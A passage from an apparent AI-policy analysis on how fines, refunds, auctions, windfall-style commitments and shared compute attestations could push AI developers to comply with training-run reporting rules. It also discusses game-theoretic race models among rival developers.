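The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, though the court might count them differently. The larger threats are having to give up any profits from the alleged violations and court orders that change how OpenAI works. The case is about testing and public statements, not compute filings, but a developer that lied about a training run could face a similar suit even if the registration law set only a small fine.

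Failing to comply hurts a developer's reputation only if someone finds out. McKernon and colleagues propose that customers check a register, but this would put pressure only on developers that sell their models.

Fines and refunds also give a developer no reason to do more than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve only models above a compliance threshold, then have developers compete in small contests so that they try to exceed the threshold. The proposal assumes that developers can't recover money spent on compliance, whether or not the regulator approves the model. A developer applying for a refund would also have to spend money on compliance before knowing whether its claim will succeed.

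### Assurance among rivals

A developer might accept limits on its own training if it knew that its rivals did the same. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled a related commitment by companies to give away much of any extremely large profits. In their model, companies benefited from joining under a wide range of conditions, and joined more often when the competition was more dangerous. The result may not carry over to limits on training, because a promise about distant profits is easier to make than one about next month's training. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) also favours voluntary commitments, because sanctions that apply to everyone can do more harm than good in some short races.

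But knowing what a rival is doing may not be enough. When Han and colleagues added developers to their model that began carefully and then copied their rival's previous move, the result did not change. In a short race for a large prize, a careless developer can gain a decisive lead before anyone responds. A sanction strong enough to stop the careless developer favoured safety, provided the prize was large, but in the version of the model that Han and colleagues solved exactly, it also stopped the developer that imposed it.

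Attested compute could give rivals earlier warning, so access to the attestations could itself be a reward. Suppose that only developers that attest may see each other's attestations, and that this access is worth $5 million to each. Attesting then leaves a developer $2.8 million better off without any payment from the government. The developer could still lie to get access. If it would lose access and pay the $1 million fine when caught, the group would have to catch a third of false attestations (2 ÷ 6) to deter lying. Access would be worth much less than $5 million if a serious competitor stayed outside the group.
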